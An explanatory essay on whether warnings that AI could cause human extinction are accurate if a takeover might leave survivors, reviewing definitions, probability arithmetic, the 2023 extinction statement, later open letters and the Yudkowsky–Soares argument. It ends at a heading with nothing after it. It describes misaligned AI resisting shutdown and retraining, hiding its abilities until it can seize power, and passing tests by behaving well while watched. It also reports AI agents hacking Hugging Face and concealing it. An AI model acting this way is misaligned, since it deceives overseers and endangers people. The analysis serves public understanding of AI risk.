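# Is it accurate to warn of human extinction from AI if people might survive?

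## What extinction, takeover and disempowerment mean

Since 2023, public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have often named human extinction as the danger. That year, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A common worry behind such warnings is that future AI systems could seize power from people and keep it. Those who share this worry disagree about what would happen to people afterward. Some expect everyone to die, while others think many would survive, possibly billions. This disagreement raises the question of whether "AI could kill everyone" is an accurate warning from someone who expects an AI takeover to leave survivors.

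Taken literally, a warning that AI could cause human extinction means only that extinction is possible, so a person who puts the chance at a few percent can give it truthfully. Many listeners will hear a forecast instead. The gap between these readings depends on which outcome the speaker has in mind and how likely the speaker thinks it is, and the usual vocabulary makes both hard to tell.

### The terms

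*Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that technology companies use the word in roughly this way, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The US government now uses it more broadly. An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and it borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, including software that recommends films. Forecasts of extinction from superintelligence use the word in the first sense.

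*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. A company might train a system to run a research programme but get one that pursues computing hardware as an end in itself.

A *takeover* happens when misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans, whether or not any humans survive. This is close to the definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. That definition excludes coups by people using obedient AI. It also excludes cases where AI systems gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

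*Extinction* is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use this strict biological sense in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and point out that a catastrophe killing billions would fall short of it. An engineered pandemic that killed seven billion of the about eight billion people alive today would be the worst event in history, but a billion people would survive. People live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last of them, not just how AI could wreck the institutions of modern civilisation.

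Even "death" is hard to define here. A Redwood Research post considers an AI that destroys the biosphere but keeps some humans alive in a shelter, or scans their brains and runs the scans as software. If the people consented to the scanning, or would be content with it on reflection, the post does not count them as dead. On the biological definition, a world with only such scans would have no humans. The post also counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

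*Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Everyone might be alive, fed and comfortable, but no vote, strike or revolt could ever again change the direction of civilisation. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a loss of control is permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that AI helps to install. An observer writing shortly afterwards might feel sure that the regime would last for ever, but could not know.

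*Existential catastrophe* is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Philosophers wanted a category wider than extinction because some futures with people in them seem about as bad as having no future. Extinction also need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves observes that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only a premature end could be a catastrophe, and that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by intelligent, sentient successors with good lives need not be one from an impartial point of view. Judging whether a catastrophe is existential, unlike judging whether everyone is dead, therefore depends partly on what one thinks makes a future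 valuable.

Two more terms concern why an AI with total power might leave anyone alive. *Slight care* is a preference for keeping humans alive that is so weak it matters only if doing so takes few resources. It might lead to a result like the shelter, since the AI could spare the people without sparing the oceans. The *trade argument* is that an AI with no such preference might spare humans anyway, because other powerful agents, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, would reward it for doing so.

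### From takeover to extinction

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Two careful people can hold different credences on the same evidence. A *flat claim* is a forecast made without a probability or a caveat, such as "everyone dies", and a later event can show a flat claim to be wrong. "I think there is a one in ten chance that everyone dies" is not a flat claim, because it gives a probability.

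For extinction by way of a superintelligence takeover, the credence breaks into three parts:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(takeover | built) × P(extinction | takeover)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. The second is the chance that it takes over if it is built. The third, *P(extinction | takeover)*, is the chance that everyone dies, given that a takeover happens.

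Suppose developers build superintelligence, the chance of a takeover is then 30%, and the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction is 25%. The chance of extinction is then 7.5% (0.30 × 0.25), and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 22.5%. If there is only an 80% chance that developers will ever build superintelligence, these figures fall to 6% and 18%.

Two forecasters might both put takeover at 30% once superintelligence exists. If one thinks a takeover would have a 95% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 10%, their estimates of extinction are 28.5% and 3%. They agree on how likely humans are to lose control of the future, and they might well support the same laws, yet their extinction figures differ almost tenfold. Forecasters who disagree about takeover can also arrive at the same extinction figure. One who puts takeover at 10% and extinction given takeover at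 75% gets 7.5%, the same as in the first example, while being far less worried about takeover. An extinction figure alone therefore doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks takeover is.

The formula leaves out every other route to extinction. People could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, without any takeover. A takeover also might not need superintelligence. In the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, and a strategic contest between them and humans that ends in destruction. Adding such routes would raise the total risk of extinction, but it would not change the arithmetic that separates takeover from extinction.

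### How usage blurs the terms

Much of the literature does not distinguish these outcomes, but Cappelen and colleagues separate four. Extinction is the complete elimination of human life. Near-extinction is a drastic reduction of the population over thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means that AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Loss of control means that AI holds political power but may leave people considerable personal freedom. Cappelen and colleagues use "humanity does not survive" for the first three but not for loss of control, and acknowledge that they are using the phrase loosely. Svarc's commentary *Defending Alignment* disputes their argument but adopts the same meaning for AI "destroying humanity".

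The choice of definition affects the probability. Cappelen and colleagues note that "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability". They estimate what they call P(doom) by listing four things that could save humanity: the science proves too hard, the world bans the research, the AI's own goals keep it from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance gets about 66%. A reader who sees "6.25% chance that humanity is destroyed" without the definition may think it means a 6.25% chance that everyone dies, but the figure also includes outcomes in which billions of people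 are still alive. If half of that probability came from outcomes with survivors, the chance of extinction would be about 3%.

*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. An official who uses this definition and a philosopher who uses Ord's broader one can therefore give different figures for "existential risk from AI" even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

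Gradual disempowerment involves no takeover at all. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, the systems seize control quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a slow loss of human influence in which no AI needs to plot against anyone. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Workers earn money, and businesses compete to supply what they want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and businesses have less reason to produce for human customers. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content than one that taxes their labour. Companies can then spend their growing wealth on influencing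 laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. Those who refuse to replace people lose ground to competitors who do replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a harsher form of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, through shares in companies or a basic income, while losing almost all their influence over economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction, but their argument does not depend on that outcome. They call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in its own right, since humanity would have lost the ability to direct its future. The term could therefore apply to a future in which people survive and live better than they do now.

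The table applies three of these tests to the same outcomes. It assumes that a loss of control, where there is one, is permanent.

| Outcome | Extinction? | Disempowerment? | Has AI "destroyed humanity" for Cappelen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in a takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billions die, and the survivors keep control and rebuild | No | No | Only if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years |
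| Everyone lives under AI rule, with wide personal freedom | No | Yes | No |
| A few people live in a shelter that AI maintains | No | Yes | Yes |
| People survive only as brain scans, by consent | Depends on whether a scan is a living person | Yes, if AI holds the power | Unclear |

In the third row, AI permanently rules over free and comfortable people. Humanity survives this future, in the philosophers' terms, but under the broader definition of existential catastrophe it could be one of the worst things ever to happen.

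People who argue over the warnings hold one of three positions. The first is that takeover by a misaligned superintelligence is close to certain if anyone builds one with present methods, and would almost certainly kill everyone. The second is that takeover is likely enough to fear, but that people could plausibly survive it because the AI cares slightly about them, because of the trade argument, or both. Redwood Research's post takes this position, with a guess of about a 25% chance of extinction given takeover. The third is that the whole forecast is overstated, usually because the people who hold this position doubt that superintelligence is near or that it would try to seize power and succeed. Someone in the first group who says that AI will kill everyone sincerely believes it, whether or not it is correct, but someone in the second group who says so is leaving out the outcome they consider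 more likely.

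## The 2023 extinction statement and what its signatories meant

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement one sentence long. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as should reducing other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. People in the first two of the groups described above could sign it in good faith, and at least one person in the third did sign it.

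More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, in the New York Times. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard AI textbooks and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

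The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that they wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or about what to do. He thought a menu of 30 possible policies "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few of them worked at the leading AI companies, and Altman had criticised the letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, as Fortune (2023) remarked, but it did not call for a pause.

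The organisers gave a second purpose in the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. An engineer who worries privately may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, even if half their colleagues worry too. With a public list, they can all see that others share their concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

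### What a signature commits someone to

On a literal reading, signers of the statement assert that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be among the world's priorities. They presuppose that AI carries some such risk, just as someone who calls for cutting "the cost of the war" presupposes that the war costs something.

The statement contains no probability, no date and no account of how everyone would die. "From AI" could mean a takeover by misaligned AI, or a terrorist group that uses an obedient system to design a plague. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could mean that AI is as likely to cause a disaster, that the disaster would be as bad, or that reducing the risk deserves as much effort.

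Someone can sincerely sign the statement while thinking extinction is unlikely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so someone who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still has a good reason to want the risk reduced. Someone who expects survivors can also sign without reservation, like the forecaster in the earlier example who puts extinction at 7.5% and a takeover with survivors at 22.5%. The statement omits the outcome this forecaster considers three times as likely, but it is compatible with that outcome, whereas "everyone dies" is not.

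How much a signature reveals about the signer's beliefs depends on how differently people with different beliefs would have behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten researchers who put extinction at 50% would sign if asked, along with six in ten of those who put it at 2% and one in twenty of those who put it at zero. A signature then multiplies the odds that the signer holds the 2% view rather than the zero view by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05), but multiplies the odds of the 50% view over the 2% view by only 1.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.60). On these numbers, a signature is good evidence that someone takes extinction seriously but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

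The list is even weaker evidence of the field's opinion. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that the names are genuine, but it published no count of people who declined. Some signers, such as Bill McKibben, who writes about climate change, and Laurence Tribe, an emeritus professor at Harvard, may have thought hard about AI but are known for other work. Surveys that ask researchers for a probability better measure what they expect.

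### The signer who did not believe in the risk

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June 2023, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had believed the statement said the same.

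He explained why he had read it that way. In a talk a month earlier, he had argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance, and that hacking and badly designed incentives could turn new technologies into catastrophes. His examples were the internet, AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. When the request to sign arrived, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which seemed to him "a really low bar". He later conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

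Schneier had published much the same view in his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, so this does not look like a retreat under pressure. He wrote there that AI worried him less than other technologies did, that fear of it reflected present society more than the future, and that people would see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

His reading is still hard to reconcile with the text, which says "the risk of extinction from AI" and not "the risk from AI". But the mistake is easy to make. People usually fear pandemics and nuclear war as catastrophes with survivors, so a reader who starts from those two examples can read "extinction" as "catastrophe" without noticing. His case shows that someone could sign the statement while rejecting its central presupposition. It is unknown how many others did the same.

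The press coverage startled Schneier. The New York Times headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", the BBC's was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Each headline was qualified with "could" or "risk", so a signer who accepted the statement's literal text had little to complain about. But the headline writers made the statement's presupposition, that AI poses a risk of extinction, into the news and dropped the part about priorities, which Schneier thought he was endorsing.

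The Center for AI Safety contributed to this coverage by heading its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That headline compares the size of the two risks, while the statement compares only the priority they deserve. The centre has since retitled the statement's page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The statement's 22 words are the same, but visitors now see "extinction", the word Schneier overlooked, in the title first.

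### Objections at the time

Many people wanted to know how AI would kill everyone. Roose noted that researchers who expected large-scale disruption sometimes did not explain how it would happen. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, listed bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and the concentration of power as real risks, but wrote of AI, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction."

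Hendrycks wanted to unite people with different fears, which explains why the statement does not say how AI would cause extinction. A more substantive reply to that omission is that people can expect to lose to a much stronger player without foreseeing its moves. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, gave a version of this argument in a July 2026 comment that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied from a later open letter. Tontchev compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against one, where no miraculous insight would save the human from losing. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that AI could take over, but a much weaker one to someone who doubts extinction, because defeat by an AI would not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Signers who meant "extinction" in the strict sense needed to explain why defeat would lead to it, and the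 statement gave no reason.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the word "priority". They granted that the chance of a future system wiping out humanity might have risen. But they argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and in May 2023 the world faced a pandemic, climate change, and a war in Ukraine that made nuclear war an imminent threat. They also thought that "from AI" suggested an autonomous rogue machine, when people using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same damage far sooner.

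Lazar and his co-authors then argued that the signers faced a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If such systems were a long way off, the harms AI was already doing to individuals and to equality should come first. Lazar and his co-authors guessed that most signers thought such systems were a long way off and believed runaway AI would need a major scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee.

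The dilemma leaves out people who expect the danger in, say, ten years and think preparation will take about as long. Hendrycks took roughly that position in the press release, pointing out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. The release also called for action on harms that people were already suffering. The statement does not rank extinction above those harms, since "a global priority" leaves room for others. Regulators have limited time, however, so extinction could still crowd out other concerns in practice, and researchers have since tested this possibility by experiment. Lazar and colleagues offered no survey to support their guess about what signers believed, and by 2026 some people at the AI companies were speaking publicly of a danger within years.

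Other critics looked at who benefited. Ng cited Matteo Wong's article in The Atlantic, which called AI doomerism "a decoy". The suspicion is that officials busy preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons are not passing laws on privacy, transparency or monopoly that would cost technology companies money. Lazar and colleagues similarly charged that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that would entrench their own power. That same month, Altman had supported a government licence for makers of the largest models, and expensive rules tend to favour firms that can afford to comply.

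The 22-word statement doesn't propose licensing or any other rule, and many signatories had nothing to gain from one. Hinton had just left Google, he said, so that he could speak more freely about the harms of AI. Meta's absence is also evidence against the theory that companies signed the statement to create a distraction, since Meta would presumably have gained as much from one as its rivals. Some executives may have had selfish reasons for saying that AI could cause extinction, but they might also believe it and be right.

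Ng also thought AI would do far more good than harm, through better medicine, safer cars and cheaper goods. He relayed a remark by the computer scientist Chris Manning that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the fears of a loud minority and believed the risks could be mitigated. He also saw merit in the investor Marc Andreessen's observation that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, as elevators and cars once did.

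None of this contradicts the statement as written. A technology can be a great benefit in most futures and still carry a small chance of causing human extinction. Manning's majority held that the risks could be mitigated, which is close to the statement's call to mitigate one of them. The history of false alarms is a better argument because it gives a reason to start from a low probability. But Ng himself noticed that, this time, prominent scientists shared the worry. He respected several of them, so he felt obliged to keep an open mind, and he promised to talk to people who could explain the danger and to report what he learned.

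### The wording of later statements

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the signers as a mix of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Within weeks, more than 50,000 people had signed.

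This time extinction appears in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns. The list starts with human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, then includes losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security, and "even potential human extinction". The Daily Beast took its headline, *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, from those last words. A reader who saw only that headline would not learn that the preamble also named outcomes in which everybody lives.

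The Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that its own 2023 letter was meant to establish a consensus about risk, while the 2025 text also called for action. Whether someone signed the 2025 text therefore doesn't reliably show what they believe about extinction. A trade unionist who thinks extinction is science fiction could sign it to protect jobs, but a researcher who puts extinction at 30% and considers a ban unworkable could not. Critics focused on workability. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, complained that the statement gave no details of how a ban would operate, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus give people a reason to work the details out.

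One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, did put extinction first. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces his comment for the institute's announcement, in which he described superintelligence as a technology that, according to its own developers, has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". He gave no estimate of his own there.

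Three prominent statements followed in the first seven months of 2026, and the operative text of two does not mention extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March with more than 900 individual signers and 313 organisations, keeps the ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in their jobs, in decisions and in companionship, and of risks to security, liberty and democracy. The closest it comes to mentioning extinction is a line about an influential fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a short warning about AI and jobs, as beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records.

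The other July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed it within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Notebookcheck reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it. The signers see a real risk that progress "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The statement warns about losing control of AI but does not address whether people would survive.

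The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the letter partly because it didn't spell out the existential threats, which he argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* let people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to the same vagueness. The letter mentions buying time to "address emerging risks", and Soares suspected that the public would think of models that break into other companies' computers, while signers would be thinking of machines that cover the continents with factories and crush humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended it because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter. This is one supporter's reading, and the text alone doesn't show why the organisers chose those words or whether they ever considered mentioning extinction.

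The signers' comments, 70 of which akrolsmir preserved, show that people with different views signed the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that governments might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, feared the destruction of key infrastructure or "the general disempowerment of humanity", and Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic wrote about "our continued survival". Robert O'Callahan (2026), an engineer at Google, said in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people who accused the signers of hype or of seeking favourable regulation were partly afraid that the signers meant it.

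Two signatories on the July list soon showed that a person can sign a text without the word "extinction" and still fear extinction. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the technology's developers sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hendrycks had said something similar about industry leaders in 2023, before they signed.

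Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed in July, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Constantin (2026) reports this in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, along with a remark by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, that concern generally rose with seniority. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time key staff still at the company agreed in public. The decoy charge fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value.

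Hubinger's estimate includes a probability and a time limit, which the 2023 statement lacks. Readers can therefore dispute the estimate, and they can see that it leaves up to a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone in that period. It does not include a probability for a takeover that people survive.

The press did not always distinguish extinction from disempowerment. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, counted Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, among those who backed Coxon. But in the words Chivers quotes, Christiano describes a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Irreversible loss of control is disempowerment, which billions of people could live through.

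## The case for saying that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean "extinction" literally, and they explain why losing to AI would kill everyone, which the 2023 statement did not do. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Soares left Google in 2014 to join it and is now its president. Until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It has since turned to what it called "raising an alarm" in an appeal for donations (MIRI 2025). At first, most of that effort went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 and which became a New York Times bestseller.

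### The claim and its conditions

The book's central claim is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone in the world builds a superintelligence with methods at all similar to today's, and with no much better understanding of AI than people have now, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

These conditions narrow the claim. It does not cover an AI that only matches human experts, because that is not a superintelligence. It also does not cover a superintelligence built much later, once engineers know how to give it the aims they want and can check that they have succeeded. People at MIRI think learning to do this could take several generations of researchers, but MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human AI would be "tragic".

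The claim applies even to a careful company or a democratic government because, in MIRI's view, nobody yet knows how to choose a superintelligence's aims. The title keeps the "if" but omits the conditions about methods and understanding. The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, does at least make clear that "it" means superhuman AI.

A conditional claim leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, but Soares has a view on that too. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a podcast host asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. He replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", though he did not think the outcome was inevitable. If a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, most of his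 uncertainty must be about whether someone will build one in that time.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay that Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and that Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed, states that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. A later version adds that, without an aggressive policy response soon, MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%". Under the formula given earlier, the probability of extinction through a takeover is the product of three probabilities, so it can exceed 90% only if each of the three does, including P(extinction | takeover). Redwood Research guessed about 25% for that last factor, so the two groups disagree sharply about what happens after a takeover, regardless of how likely they think one is.

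### Aims that nobody chose

The argument from indifference, which does not require an AI that hates people, starts with AI companies' attempt to build systems that can complete long, difficult projects. Such a system has to keep working toward a result when its plans go wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan as soon as something blocks it.

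An AI has an aim, in the sense used here, if it keeps steering events toward a particular result, whether or not it feels anything. People could prevent that result by switching the system off or retraining it to seek a different one. A capable system with almost any aim would therefore tend to resist both, even if nobody had given it an instinct for self-preservation.

Developers do not write the aim they want into the system. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network behaves well in training, and engineers cannot determine the resulting aims from those numbers. Bensinger and his colleagues say that AI systems are "grown" rather than designed. Training checks only behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour.

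Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it produced people who care about many things, including the taste of sugar and fat. That taste led our ancestors to nourishing food, and it now leads people with food factories to invent junk food. An AI's aims might likewise match its developers' wishes in training and differ from them once the AI has far more power. The analogy shows that aims can drift from what a process selected for, but not that the original target disappears entirely, since plenty of people still want children. Bensinger and his colleagues also grant that machine learning is much less random than natural selection.

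They think testing would not settle whether an AI is safe. An AI that intended to seize power would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, and a laboratory test never gives it a real chance to take over the world. Its aims might therefore become clear only when people could no longer correct them. Engineers normally learn from a failure and try again, but they could not do so if the failure killed everyone.

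Some evidence now supports parts of this step. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares told the podcast host that the incident gave him hope, because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument and, as far as anyone knew, did no lasting harm. The incident shows that a leading company can train systems that act against its wishes and conceal their actions, but it provides little evidence about what a superintelligence would do with people after it had won.

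### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nobody can predict what a superintelligence would aim for, but the argument does not depend on what the aim is. An AI trying to prove theorems could use more computers, and one trying to make as many copies of some object as possible could use more raw material. Both would need energy and would do better if nobody could interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect almost any misaligned superintelligence to gather as much matter, energy and control as it can.

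Humans depend on the same matter and energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a blog post from before the book, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also hold energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years.

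Soares argues that an AI would not leave the Earth alone just because space contains vastly more of everything, since it could mine both the asteroids and the Earth. An AI with no concern for people would harvest the biosphere if it held more energy than it took to collect, even though the sun holds far more. Taking the sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone, even if the AI never attacked anyone. If it surrounded the sun with collectors that captured its light, the Earth would freeze.

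Construction on Earth could kill everyone sooner. Machines that build more machines can multiply very fast, and Bensinger and his colleagues think that the machines' waste heat and pollution could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. They compare humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without thinking about it.

Either route would also kill the last survivors. A remote island might protect people from a plague, or a well-stocked bunker from a war, but neither refuge would keep them alive for long on a planet that had lost its sunlight or become too hot for life.

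The AI might also kill people as a precaution. Even if humans could not threaten a superintelligence themselves, they would have just shown that they could build one, and they might build another with different aims that could compete with the first. The AI could prevent this by watching everyone forever, but Soares thinks that killing them would be easier. He calls the conclusion "overdetermined", meaning that either the resources or the threat of a rival would be reason enough to kill everyone.

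Soares then takes up the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. Cows survive, he says, because people cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful to them. Horses are a less encouraging example, since their numbers fell steeply after the car arrived, and those that remain are mostly there because some people like keeping them. Economists sometimes make the objection more formally, using David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Under this law, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker partner, since each can specialise. Bensinger and his colleagues reply that the law assumes both sides will trade. It doesn't protect the weaker side if the stronger one gains more by taking what it has, and an AI could replace human workers with more copies of itself.

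All this assumes that the AI can win. *The Problem* asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, so that they do almost 200 years of thinking in a week. Bensinger and his colleagues accept that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. They expect a superintelligence to reduce this delay partly by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test and copy quickly. They also expect it to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. They compare the resulting conflict to one between a modern army and an army of the 11th century.

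Soares limits his post to an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity" and to other sentient life. If his reasoning works, it shows what follows from indifference, but not that a superintelligence would be indifferent. He acknowledged this when commenters pressed him, writing that "this point alone is not enough to carry the argument" that everyone will probably die. That argument also requires that AI be unlikely to care about people at all. Soares believes this because he thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human aims in full.

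This limit matters because some of the gains from killing people would be small. If Soares's figure is right, burning the whole biosphere would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That gain would still be worth taking for an AI that gives human lives no weight. It might not be for an AI that cares slightly about people, or one that expects a reward for sparing them, as in the trade argument. The argument from indifference is therefore strongest when the AI doesn't care about people at all and gains nothing by sparing them, and it weakens quickly as either changes.

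### What the authors mean by the title

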